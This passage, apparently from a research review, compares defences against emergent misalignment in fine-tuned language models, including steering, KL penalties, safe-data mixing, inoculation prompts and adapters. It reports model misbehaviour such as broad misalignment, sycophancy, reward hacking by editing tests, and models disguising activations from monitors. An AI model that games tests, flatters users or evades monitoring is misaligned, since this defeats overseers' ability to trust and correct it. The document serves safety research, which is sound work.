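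They also suggest a way to choose a prompt without training a model for each candidate. Prompts that make the original model show the trait more strongly tend to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The rule failed in the fifth case, a Qwen model without chat training, because no prompt made the model cheat, yet some prompts still protected it. A small change in wording can make a prompt much less effective, as happened in the sycophancy experiment when "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was changed to "Respond as if".

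### Mixing in safe examples

Harmful fine-tuning data contain no decent answers on other subjects, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Kaczér and colleagues spread harmless requests and answers from a public dataset evenly through the harmful data. Their standard amount is 5%, or about 270 added examples for 5,400 harmful ones.

Many harmless examples do little to oppose misalignment, because a misaligned model finds them as easy to predict as an aligned one does. Kaczér and colleagues therefore look for examples on which the two kinds of model differ. They compare perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean loss per token and measures how badly a model predicts a text. The selection has four steps:

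1. Fine-tune several models on other harmful datasets, so that each becomes broadly misaligned.
2. Compute the loss of each misaligned model, and of the original aligned model, on every candidate answer.
3. Rank the candidates by the relative gap between the two.
4. Discard refusals, and add the highest-ranked examples that remain to the fine-tuning data.

If L⁰ is the loss of the aligned model and L̄ the average loss of the misaligned models, the score is

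s = (L̄ − L⁰) / (L⁰ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps answers with an unusually low L⁰ from dominating the ranking. An answer with L⁰ = 1.0 and L̄ = 1.4 scores almost 0.4, while an answer that both kinds of model predict equally well scores 0. Adding high-scoring examples makes the broad solution fit the training data worse than the narrow one, so the two no longer tie.

Step 4 is needed because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests, so refusals dominate the top of the ranking. Training on many of them made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. None of the misaligned models in step 1 were trained on the dataset under test. In the insecure code test, for example, they were trained on medical, legal and security advice. The method therefore doesn't need the harmful data in advance, but it assumes that the unwanted trait resembles one that researchers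 already know how to produce.

### Five defences on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most detailed of the three comparisons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch with a rank-32 LoRA and applied one defence at a time. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first on general questions and then on held-out questions from the training domain. The aim is to lower the first percentage without changing the second.

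| Defence | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 |
| Preventative steering | 0.08 / 51.28 | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 3.64 / 52.98 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 |
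| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 / 53.17 | 16.46 / 18.07 | 9.75 / 52.47 | 17.88 / 14.67 |
| Random safe data, 5% | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 |
| Selected safe data, 5% | 0.30 / 52.80 | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 |

On average, preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6%, and selected safe data reduced it by 94.3%. By the same calculation, the reduction was about 92% for the KL penalty, 87% for random safe data, 42% for inoculation prompting and 2% for the feature-distance penalty.

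The two leading methods differed in how much of the narrow behaviour the models learned. With selected safe data, the models learned it as fully as they did without a defence. Steering reduced the rate of bad legal advice on legal questions from 22.73% to 3.93%, so the model learned little of what the data taught. Its share of incoherent legal answers also fell, from 32% to 6%, which means the steered model mostly kept giving acceptable advice.

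Using a weaker vector helps on only some datasets. On medical advice, steering at strength 1.5 instead of 5 still cut broad misalignment by about 93%, and the model learned nearly the whole lesson (49.53% against 51.73%). On legal advice, strength 1 removed only about 63% of the broad misalignment but also removed about 40% of the lesson. On insecure code, the model still learned the lesson at every strength, probably because writing code with a hidden flaw depends less on the malice direction than giving reckless advice does.

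The result for the feature-distance penalty is little evidence for or against the method, most likely because every strength tested was too low. Kaczér and colleagues varied the strength from 0.01 to 1.0, and neither broad misalignment nor learning of the narrow task changed much. A penalty strong enough to restrict training should have reduced both.

Adding random safe data also made the model less coherent. When the added examples came to 20% of the harmful data, 24% to 33% of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 11% to 23% without a defence. With selected data, 11% to 14% were incoherent. Using the original model to write new answers to randomly chosen safe prompts had a similar benefit, which suggests that the incoherence comes partly from unfamiliar writing and not from the choice of topics.

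The gap between the two best-scoring methods is too small to rank them. Nearly all of these scores come from single training runs, and Kaczér and colleagues report both 2.21% and 2.96% for the KL penalty at the same strength on legal advice. They also chose each method's strength on these same datasets. The general questions are the eight that Betley and colleagues selected, each in three formats, so the rates without a defense are probably higher than they would be on a broader set.

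The order changes somewhat on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where steering reduced misalignment by about 98% on average, selected safe data by 87%, random safe data by 82% and inoculation prompting by 80%. Steering also suppressed more of what the fine-tuning data taught than it did on the smaller model: bad medical advice on medical questions fell from 64% to 3%. Selected data no longer had a clear advantage over answers written by the original model, which reduced misalignment by about 86% and left far fewer incoherent answers. Using 5% selected data was not enough for the larger model, but ten times as much reduced misalignment by roughly 96% or more on every dataset.

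Compute time is unlikely to decide the choice between these methods. Producing a steering vector takes less than one hour on a single graphics processor. Scoring 10,000 candidate examples with four models takes about 0.7 hours, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs, though the 0.7 hours excludes training the misaligned models. The additional examples lengthen each run in proportion to their number.

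### The same defences on harmless tasks

A company that offers fine-tuning would have to apply a defence to every customer's training run, and most customers have harmless data. Kaczér and colleagues therefore tested whether the methods hinder ordinary learning.

One test changes the meaning of arithmetic symbols, so a model has to override something it has learned very thoroughly. In the simplest version, + means multiplication and × means addition, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%, depending on which symbols had changed. Steering, inoculation prompting, safe data and the feature-distance penalty made little difference to these scores. With the KL penalty, the scores stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

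The penalty is bound to resist such a change, because the original model gives the new answers very low probabilities. But it should not make the change impossible. Suppose that the original model gives the correct new token a probability of one in a million, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the total loss

−log p + 0.1 · [ p log( p / 10⁻⁶ ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − 10⁻⁶) ) ]

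is lowest when p is about 0.68. A solution needs several such tokens in a row, so the share of fully correct solutions would be lower than that, but not zero. The complete failure probably also has to do with how training proceeds or how the two terms are scaled in practice.

In a more realistic test, Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in training data for chat models. The original model answered none correctly in the required form. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 44.55%. The penalty therefore does not block every new skill, and the symbol test may exaggerate its harm.

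Steering with the malice vector improved the Faroese results further. The average over five training runs rose steadily with the vector's strength, from 40.7% without steering to 48.9% at strength 5, and runs at the same strength differed by only about a point. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may prevent overfitting. Since malice has no obvious connection to Faroese, a random vector of the same length would show whether the direction matters.

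Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning when Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a judge scored them. The table shows accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.66 |
| With steering, strength 1 | 66.00 |
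| With steering, strength 5 | 38.33 |
| With KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 87.66 |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.00 |
| With safe data, 20% | 93.66 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are fixed and the vector only affects how the model processes them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers while the vector alters its activations. If the vector spoils those answers, there is little worth reinforcing, and Kaczér and colleagues saw the reward collapse during training. Inviting malice does not seem to be the cause, because requesting it through the inoculation prompt did no harm. The experiment was small, with one vector, one task and no harmful trait, so it shows a drawback of steering in reinforcement learning but does not test whether steering protects against harmful traits.

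### Seven methods with little alignment data

Kaczér's group could draw on a large store of safe examples. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, looked at a harder situation, in which developers have few examples of good behaviour and these do not cover all the contexts where a trait might appear. They compared seven ways of using such alignment data:

- **Mixing:** add the examples to the training data, with or without extra weight.
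- **KL penalty:** compute the penalty on the alignment data, not on the task data.
- **Representation constraint:** apply a feature-distance penalty at every layer, again on the alignment data.
- **Gradient projection:** remove from each task gradient the part that would affect the loss on the alignment data.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** train on pairs of better and worse answers alongside the task.
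- **Safe LoRA:** project the LoRA update onto directions computed from the difference between the model's weights before and after chat training.
- **O-LoRA:** learn the task and the alignment data in separate LoRA modules whose subspaces are perpendicular to each other.

This gradient projection differs from those that remove a trait direction. If g is the weight gradient on the task data and a the weight gradient on the alignment data, training uses

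g′ = g − ( g·a / ‖a‖² ) a

A small plain gradient step of size η then changes the loss on the alignment data by −η(a·g′), which is zero. Nobody has to find or name the trait, but the method protects only behaviour that the alignment data measure.

In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers as alignment data. They wanted a model that gives bad advice on medical questions and good answers on everything else, and they plotted these two goals against each other. Most methods have an adjustable strength, so each produces a range of results, from full learning with poor alignment to good alignment with little learning. A result is on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, if every result that beats it on one goal does worse on the other.

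No method fully reached both goals, but the KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between them. Mixing in the examples at ordinary weight slightly lowered general alignment, while a higher weight raised it but weakened the medical lesson. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the plot, and O-LoRA did so poorly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of the plot.

Mixing and the KL penalty used the same examples but produced different results. Mixing teaches the model to reproduce particular answers, which it can do without staying aligned elsewhere. The KL penalty compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities with those of the original model, so each example carries more information about how the original model behaves. Mixing worked better with a more diverse safety dataset.

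The other experiment is closer to what developers want, because it teaches the model something harmless. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. In part of the data, the user always proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. Training improved the model's maths but also made it confirm wrong answers to maths questions and, to a lesser extent, wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. The alignment data consisted only of corrections to wrong claims about capitals.

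Here, gradient projection reached the best combination of maths skill and resistance to sycophancy, though the KL penalty and the representation constraint also did well. The confidence intervals over six training runs were wide, and projection has no adjustable strength setting, so it produced a single point rather than a curve. The result is still a notable success, because Nadaf and Grant's group achieved little by projecting trait directions out of the gradient. Projecting against the gradient on alignment data may work better because it adapts at every step, but nobody has compared the two kinds of projection on the same task.

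The alignment data protected mainly against traits in similar contexts. Only corrections about greatest common divisors could prevent sycophancy on that topic. To study this pattern, Azarbal and colleagues taught the same kind of model to assign colours to points according to a rule and a trigger word. When they then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, the model lost the original rule for every other category. Adding one word from another category mostly restored the rule for that word alone. Adding five words from one category began to restore it for others, but least for words about negative emotions, which were closest in meaning to the reversed ones. If the same holds for real traits, a small alignment dataset is least reliable on topics close to the subject of the fine-tuning data.

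### Adapters that carry the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that brings out the trait, and preventative steering needs a vector that does. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use a trained LoRA module for the same purpose:

1. Train a LoRA module on text that shows only the unwanted trait. The text can be about subjects unrelated to the task.
2. Freeze this inoculation adapter and attach it to the model. Train a new LoRA module on the task data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
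3. Remove the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the task module.

Leaving out scaling constants, an adapted weight matrix during step 2 is

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the frozen inoculation adapter and only B₂A₂ can change. The deployed matrix is W + B₂A₂. As with a steering vector, the adapter already supplies part of what the training answers call for. Unlike a vector, it responds to the input, so it can supply the trait where the text calls for it.

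Two variants use gates, small trainable functions that produce values between 0 and 1 for each token. In the gated adapter, the gates turn down the frozen inoculation adapter where it is not needed for the task data. In the complementary version, they also turn up the task module wherever they turn down the inoculation adapter, and vice versa. The gates learn 30 times as fast as the task module, so they settle before the task module has learned much of the trait. Developers discard the gates after training.

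Riché and colleagues tested the three versions against inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation and a KL penalty in nine setups. In each setup, the training answers show two traits at once, and both could spread to other subjects.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating levels of confidence | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
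| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, no chat training | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

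To average over such different traits, they rescaled each score. The original model scores 0 for both the wanted and the unwanted trait. A model trained on clean data scores 1 for the wanted trait, and a model trained without a defence scores 1 for the unwanted trait.

On average, concept ablation and the KL penalty gave a worse trade-off than the adapters, and the KL penalty did worst. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting were the best of the older methods. The plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but lost more of the wanted one than steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary version suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as steering and kept roughly as much of the wanted trait as undefended training did. Results varied widely between setups, and the confidence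 intervals are too wide to show how large the advantage over steering is.

The last three setups use traits that a prompt cannot easily bring out. In the cipher setup, Riché and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 French answers with every letter shifted by a rule, so it never saw an ordinary French word. With any of the three adapters, the model learned to speak French but did not reliably learn the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. Steering worked in two of these three setups, while concept ablation did only slightly better than inoculation prompting. For the model without chat training, only the adapters reduced sycophancy, and only partly.

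A control experiment shows that the content of the adapter matters. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as no defence. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped a little in several setups, but much less than an adapter for the matching trait. Training the inoculation adapter and the task module on questions from different sources, rather than the same source, made no significant difference, so developers could train an adapter for a trait once and use it for many tasks.

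Only one of the three comparisons includes concept ablation, and it uses a modified version. The original method compares activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the task data. Riché and colleagues compared the original model with one that carried the inoculation adapter, took the five main directions of difference at each of three layers, and used a language model to select those that represent the unwanted trait. They argue that this is fairer because their adapter and the ablation then draw on the same information. It might also produce cleaner directions, since the adapter contains only the unwanted trait. But the language model may miss relevant directions, and a layer without a selected direction gets no projection. The poor average is therefore evidence against this version of the method in these setups, and does not refute the large reductions that other researchers have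 found for insecure code.

### Why the rankings disagree

The KL penalty was among the best methods in one study, worked well but had drawbacks in another, and was the worst in the third. The studies applied it to different text and had different goals for what the model should learn, which helps explain the differences in results.

| Study | Text for the KL penalty | Wanted result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
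| Kaczér and colleagues | The harmful training data | Bad answers in one domain only | Little broad misalignment, but a weaker lesson |
| Azarbal and colleagues, medical test | About 300 safe examples | Bad medical advice only | Among the best |
| Riché and colleagues | Mostly 1,000 neutral examples | A trait such as French on all subjects | Worst on average |

A penalty on the training data directly opposes what the model is meant to learn. A penalty on other text can work well if the model should apply what it learns in only one domain, as in the medical experiment, because it doesn't interfere with learning in that domain. But if the model should speak French everywhere, the same penalty defeats the purpose by discouraging French replies to neutral questions.

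Riché and colleagues object to experiments that count a narrow harmful skill as the wanted result. They argue that developers rarely want training to affect only its original domain, and that such experiments favour methods that limit generalisation of every kind. In contrast, Azarbal and colleagues argue that some behaviour is useful in one role and dangerous outside it. For example, a model that manages workers might benefit from a modest tendency to seek power, which nobody would want in its other conversations.

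The ranking of methods in Kaczér's experiments also depends on whether retaining the narrow harmful skill counts in a method's favour. If it does, selected safe data are clearly better than steering, which loses most of the bad legal advice. Otherwise, that loss may even be welcome, and steering looks like the best defence for supervised fine-tuning, since it suppressed the most misalignment at both model sizes and did not hinder learning on either harmless task.

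The effect of inoculation prompting depends heavily on the data and the model. Tan and colleagues found that it almost eliminated emergent misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact, whereas Kaczér and colleagues measured a reduction of only 42% in their smaller model. Both used nearly the same prompt, with "malicious" and "evil" in a different order. Part of the gap may come from model size, because the reduction rose to 80% at 32 billion parameters and Tan's main results come from GPT-4.1. Larger models may follow the prompt more fully, and Wichers and colleagues found that prompts usually protect better when they bring out the trait more strongly. Riché and colleagues found that Tan's prompt often failed to make their own models misaligned before training. Of the ten rewordings they tried, one about a villainous adviser worked better.

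The results on the narrow behaviour differ mostly because the datasets differ. Both groups tested insecure code, and both found that models kept the narrow behaviour under inoculation prompting. Kaczér's models lost much of it only on legal, medical and security advice, and mainly at the larger size. Tan's group did not test bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt's distinction between covert tasks and openly harmful answers is consistent with this explanation, although the bad advice in these datasets is meant to be subtle.

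Tuning is harder for an outsider to judge. For preventative steering, Riché and colleagues tried strengths of 1 and 5 and kept 5. Kaczér and colleagues also chose 5, and at that strength the model lost much of the legal lesson. For the KL penalty, Riché and colleagues picked the best of three strengths in every setup. For steering and inoculation prompting, they picked the best of three prompts in the four setups with emergent misalignment. They made no such selection for their plain adapter, which makes its good results more credible.

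Each group that introduced a new method (selected safe data, inoculation adapters or BLOCK-EM) found its own method to be the best overall. Only Azarbal and colleagues compared methods without introducing one, and they tested neither preventative steering nor concept ablation.

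## Results under other training methods and longer training

Most of the experiments so far trained LoRA adapters on fixed answers for one to three epochs. A developer may instead train every weight, train for longer or use reinforcement learning. Each of these changes can affect how much of a trait the model acquires and whether a defence still works.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt, at the University of Oxford, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure-code data with both methods, using the same examples, prompt format and starting weights. They report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, so incoherent answers lower the rate.

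| Starting model | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| With chat training | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Without chat training | 1.84% | 0.06% |

Models showed almost no misalignment after full fine-tuning across four training runs per condition. This result also held across several learning rates and for up to three epochs.

Misalignment also varied with the rank of the LoRA, falling from 10.4% of answers at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Part of this decline is an artefact, because models trained at higher ranks answered more of the general questions with code, which rarely counts as misaligned. Among coherent answers in prose, the rate still fell from 15.8% to 3.1%.

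Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to capacity. They argue that a low-rank update has too few degrees of freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already represents. Full fine-tuning has room for the separate mechanism. To test this, they pushed the activations along the persona direction and measured how the loss on insecure code changed. Before training, the slope was −0.52, so a push towards the persona made the insecure code easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so the push had almost no effect.

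The slope before training is weaker evidence than the checkpoints saved during full fine-tuning. The slope was −0.37 for secure code, so most of the benefit does not depend on the code being insecure. Both methods also start from the same weights, and therefore the same slope. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at the checkpoints, so the model did not adopt the persona early and drop it later.

The larger weight change in full fine-tuning also doesn't explain why it avoids the persona. Drake and Eberstadt penalized the squared distance between the trained and original weights. Misalignment stayed at about 1% or less at every penalty strength, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code at all.

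None of this makes full fine-tuning a defence. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the same model on bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers. They suggest that this kind of data lies closer to broad misalignment in the model's representations, so that fitting it leads there however much capacity is available. Their direct measurements of that distance barely separate the two datasets. The slope at the end of training does better, since it puts four datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates:

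| Training data | Size of slope after full fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four items would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in 24, and each rate comes from models trained with a single random seed. The measurement also requires the fully trained model, which a developer could test directly for misalignment.

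The contrast on insecure code may not hold for other models either. Wang and colleagues obtained broad misalignment from GPT-4o with full fine-tuning on insecure code. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed at most about 2% misalignment at every LoRA rank, so a defence tested on insecure code in a small Qwen model has little misalignment to prevent.

At 32 billion parameters, LoRA did produce enough misalignment to test two defences. One was a form of concept ablation that projects a single persona direction out of a band of late layers during training. The other was inoculation prompting, with a prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise.

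| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No defence | 4.75% |
| Persona direction ablated | 1.6% |
| Random direction ablated | 4.4% |
| Inoculation prompt | 0.0% |

With 800 answers per model, these rates correspond to 38, 13, 35 and 0 misaligned answers. The gap between the persona direction and the random one is too large to be sampling noise. But each row is a single training run, and the undefended rate was 3.4% in the main comparison and 5.1% in the test of different ranks.

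Ablation largely preserved the narrow behavior, since the models trained with the persona ablation and the random ablation wrote insecure code at similar rates (8.0% and 10.4%). Inoculation prompting reduced the share of insecure code from 28% to 10%, so the model lost most of what it had learned from the data. Drake and Eberstadt call this effect selective because the model wrote coherent code more often than before, which is a fair description if the aim is a model that can still program.

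The persona direction was computed from answers by models that were already misaligned, so a developer who copied the method would first have to produce a misaligned model.

### Why the sign of the steering matters

The doubling of misalignment mentioned in earlier sections also comes from Drake and Eberstadt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning, while subtracting the persona direction from its activations throughout. The subtraction raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three training runs, and by at least 23 percentage points in each. At half the strength, misalignment reached 37.8% in the only run they report. Nadaf did not repeat the experiment but quotes its result as a rise from 24% to 51%, which comes from a single run.

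In a finished model, subtracting a malicious direction works roughly like removing it. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports a typical case for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model could pass an impossible coding test only by editing the test. Subtracting a direction for "going badly" from the activations lowered the rate of hacking, while adding it raised the rate from 41% to 75%, and to 87% at twice the strength.

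During training, the weights can adjust, which reverses the effect. Let p = v̂·h be the position of an activation h along the persona direction v̂. Suppose p is 0 in the original model and the later layers predict the harmful answers best when they receive a value of 3.

| Operation during training | Value that later layers receive | p after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | p | 3 |
| Add 2 | p + 2 | 1 |
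| Subtract 2 | p − 2 | 5 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, training changes p until the later layers receive 3. Adding 2 leaves less for the weights to learn. Subtracting 2 makes the weights learn more to compensate, so the later layers receive more than 3 once the developers stop subtracting.

Under projection, the data no longer produce a gradient along the direction, so they don't change p. Addition and subtraction let that gradient through, and the constant only determines where training stops.

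Results on bad advice agree with all three rows. Kaczér and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment by adding a malice vector when training on medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a persona direction doubled misalignment, and Nadaf eliminated it by projecting out a persona subspace when training on financial advice. The three experiments used different models, and only Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights, so the results are only loosely comparable.

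Like BLOCK-EM, Nadaf's projection is evidence against Drake and Eberstadt's rule about openly harmful training answers, because the financial advice was openly harmful too. The danger seems to come from subtracting a fixed amount, which projection does not do. Nadaf also reports that misalignment fell at both of the other model sizes where Drake and Eberstadt ran the projection.

They also pushed a 7-billion-parameter model towards the persona while training it on insecure code, and no broad misalignment resulted. They take this as evidence that movement along a direction cannot install the trait. But the same result would be expected from the table, because a vector that supplies the persona during training removes the training pressure to learn it, as in preventative steering. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, since insecure code barely affects a model of this size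 anyway.

In the random controls, subtracting a random direction of the same length should have had no effect, but it lowered misalignment to between 15.5% and 19.4%, and the table doesn't show why. Perhaps any constant disturbance makes the harmful behavior slightly harder to learn. This drop makes the contrast with the persona direction larger, whatever its cause.

### One subspace used in different ways

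In experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf applies several operations to the same subspace. This subspace comes from the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers described earlier, with 12 pairs of prompts for each of the four domains. Nadaf uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the differences in activation. The interventions use up to four of these directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and Nadaf fixed the directions before training any model on harmful data.

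| Operation | When | Misaligned answers | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of the activations | During training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Project out of the weight gradient | During training | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Keep only the gradient inside the subspace | During training | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Project out of the activations | After training | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Add the main direction to the activations | Original model | 45.4% | 0.0% |

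The last row is evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment without any fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% when the added vector had 15% of an activation's typical length to 45.4% when it had 30%. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment in this range. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were still coherent.

Timing also makes a large difference. The projection prevented misalignment when it was used throughout training, but removed only about a third of it when Nadaf applied it to an already misaligned model. Drake and Eberstadt also only partly reduced misalignment after training. In their 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own persona direction during generation cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, and ablating the direction from the insecure-code model did not help. So a trained model seems to express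 the trait through more routes than the one that matters most during training.

The failure of gradient projection is the most important result here for gradient methods. The projection also did not hinder the model from learning the narrow behavior it was trained on. The model gave bad financial advice in 81.9% of scored answers, compared with 80.1% in the matching run.

A little algebra shows how the projection can fail. Suppose that one of the matrices that write into the residual stream starts as W⁰ and that training changes it by ΔW. For an input x, its output along a persona direction v̂ is

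v̂ᵀW⁰x + v̂ᵀΔWx

The projection keeps the second term at zero, but the original matrix W⁰ can already produce output along v̂, and its input x changes as earlier layers learn. If x changes by Δx, the output along the persona direction changes by v̂ᵀW⁰Δx, which no projection of ΔW prevents. Training can therefore still activate the persona by changing the inputs to the original weights.

Nadaf's other measurements fit this explanation. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change in the misaligned models, so most of the learning happened elsewhere. Subtracting that component from a finished model did not reliably reduce misalignment. In the third row of the table, where only updates inside the subspace were kept, the model became less misaligned but also learned much less of the narrow task, giving bad financial advice in about half of its answers.

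Nadaf compared the weight changes of three misaligned models and found eight output directions in which those changes were concentrated. Preventing weight changes along these directions in a new fine-tuning run lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A finer measure, based on the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers, fell about 3.6 times as far as with random directions, but the p-value was 0.052 when Nadaf treated each prompt as one observation. The constraint also weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. For this trait, intervening on the activations has worked much better than intervening on the weight gradient.

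### Longer training

Emergent misalignment usually grows as training continues. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs it increased roughly with the logarithm of the reduction in training loss. A defence that looks adequate after one epoch therefore usually has more misalignment to prevent after two or three.

Penalties have done badly under longer training. Misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM during a second epoch. Nadaf describes a similar failure in the work that introduced persona vectors, where Chen and colleagues added a loss term penalising the trait direction and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

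Nadaf's projection lasted longer. After two epochs, 0.024% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the projection. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment came back even though the penalised latents stayed suppressed, so replacing the penalty with a hard constraint like Nadaf's on the same latents would probably not have helped. Nadaf's method covers several directions at three layers, which may leave fewer other ways for fine-tuning to produce misalignment.

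The projected model never learned to give bad financial advice, even after two epochs. Broader harmful behaviour may therefore have failed to appear because the projection kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour at all. A stricter test would need a defence that preserves the narrow behaviour for two epochs and still prevents the broad one.

A defence may also stop before training does. In an experiment by Soligo and colleagues, a KL penalty kept a model's misalignment narrow, but the model became broadly misaligned after a little further training without the penalty.

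The model changes after the penalty is removed because the loss on text practically never reaches zero, so the gradient keeps updating the weights. The penalty kept the model from the broad solution only while it was applied, and that solution is still the easier one to reach. In the simple example with the parts a and b, removing the penalty would have no effect, because the gradient is zero once the output is right.

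KL penalties can still be useful despite this result. A developer who stops training with the penalty in place keeps the narrow model, and an unprotected model would also become misaligned on the same harmful data. But a model that has learned a lesson narrowly may not stay narrow if a customer trains it again. The gradients that Grant and colleagues measured in a steered model suggest that steering may share this weakness. Neither result addresses the more worrying possibility that later training on harmless data could also broaden the misbehaviour.

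### Reinforcement learning and production training

Preventative steering made the reward collapse in the reinforcement learning test on school maths problems, but that test involved no harmful trait. Reward hacking is the more natural test because a model can learn it even if no human has written a bad example.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's production training environments became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute followed up that work using non-production environments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found low rates of misalignment on every test except one, called Frame Colleague.

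Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompts and found that misalignment was highest, on average, with the prompt that asked the model to hack. A reader pointed out that this seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. A reply in the discussion agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. For now, the evidence for inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiments.

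Work on steering against reward hacking has concentrated on finished models. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. They compared activations from passages in which the model decided to cheat with passages in which it declined, and took the difference as a hacking direction v. As the model reasons, they limit how far its activations can go in that direction:

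h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

where v has length 1 and τ is a threshold. Activations below the threshold stay as they are. Meek and colleagues report that this reduced hacking considerably at little cost to the model's abilities, and that vectors from programming tasks also worked in other domains.

A cap of this kind might suit reinforcement learning better than a constant vector because it would leave most of the model's reasoning unchanged, so the model could still produce good answers to learn from. But for activations above the threshold, a cap resembles a projection, and the model could learn to represent the decision to cheat in another way. Meek and colleagues did not use the cap during training. They cite evidence that capable models can learn to disguise their activations when developers train them against a monitor.

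No study discussed here reports that a developer used preventative steering, concept ablation, a latent penalty or gradient projection to train a released model, though developers may have done so. A search for steering during reinforcement learning found no tests of it as a defence against reward hacking, but the search did not cover gradient methods or system cards, the documents that accompany new models, where developers would probably disclose such use. Anthropic's study comes closest because it took place in production environments, but the defence was a prompt.

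## Audits of side effects

A defence that keeps a trait out of a model may also have unintended effects on the model's other behaviour. Researchers have usually checked preventative steering for such effects with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. A stable MMLU score shows that the model has kept its earlier knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can learn new things, still refuses harmful requests or behaves differently under another prompt.

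### New facts and general knowledge

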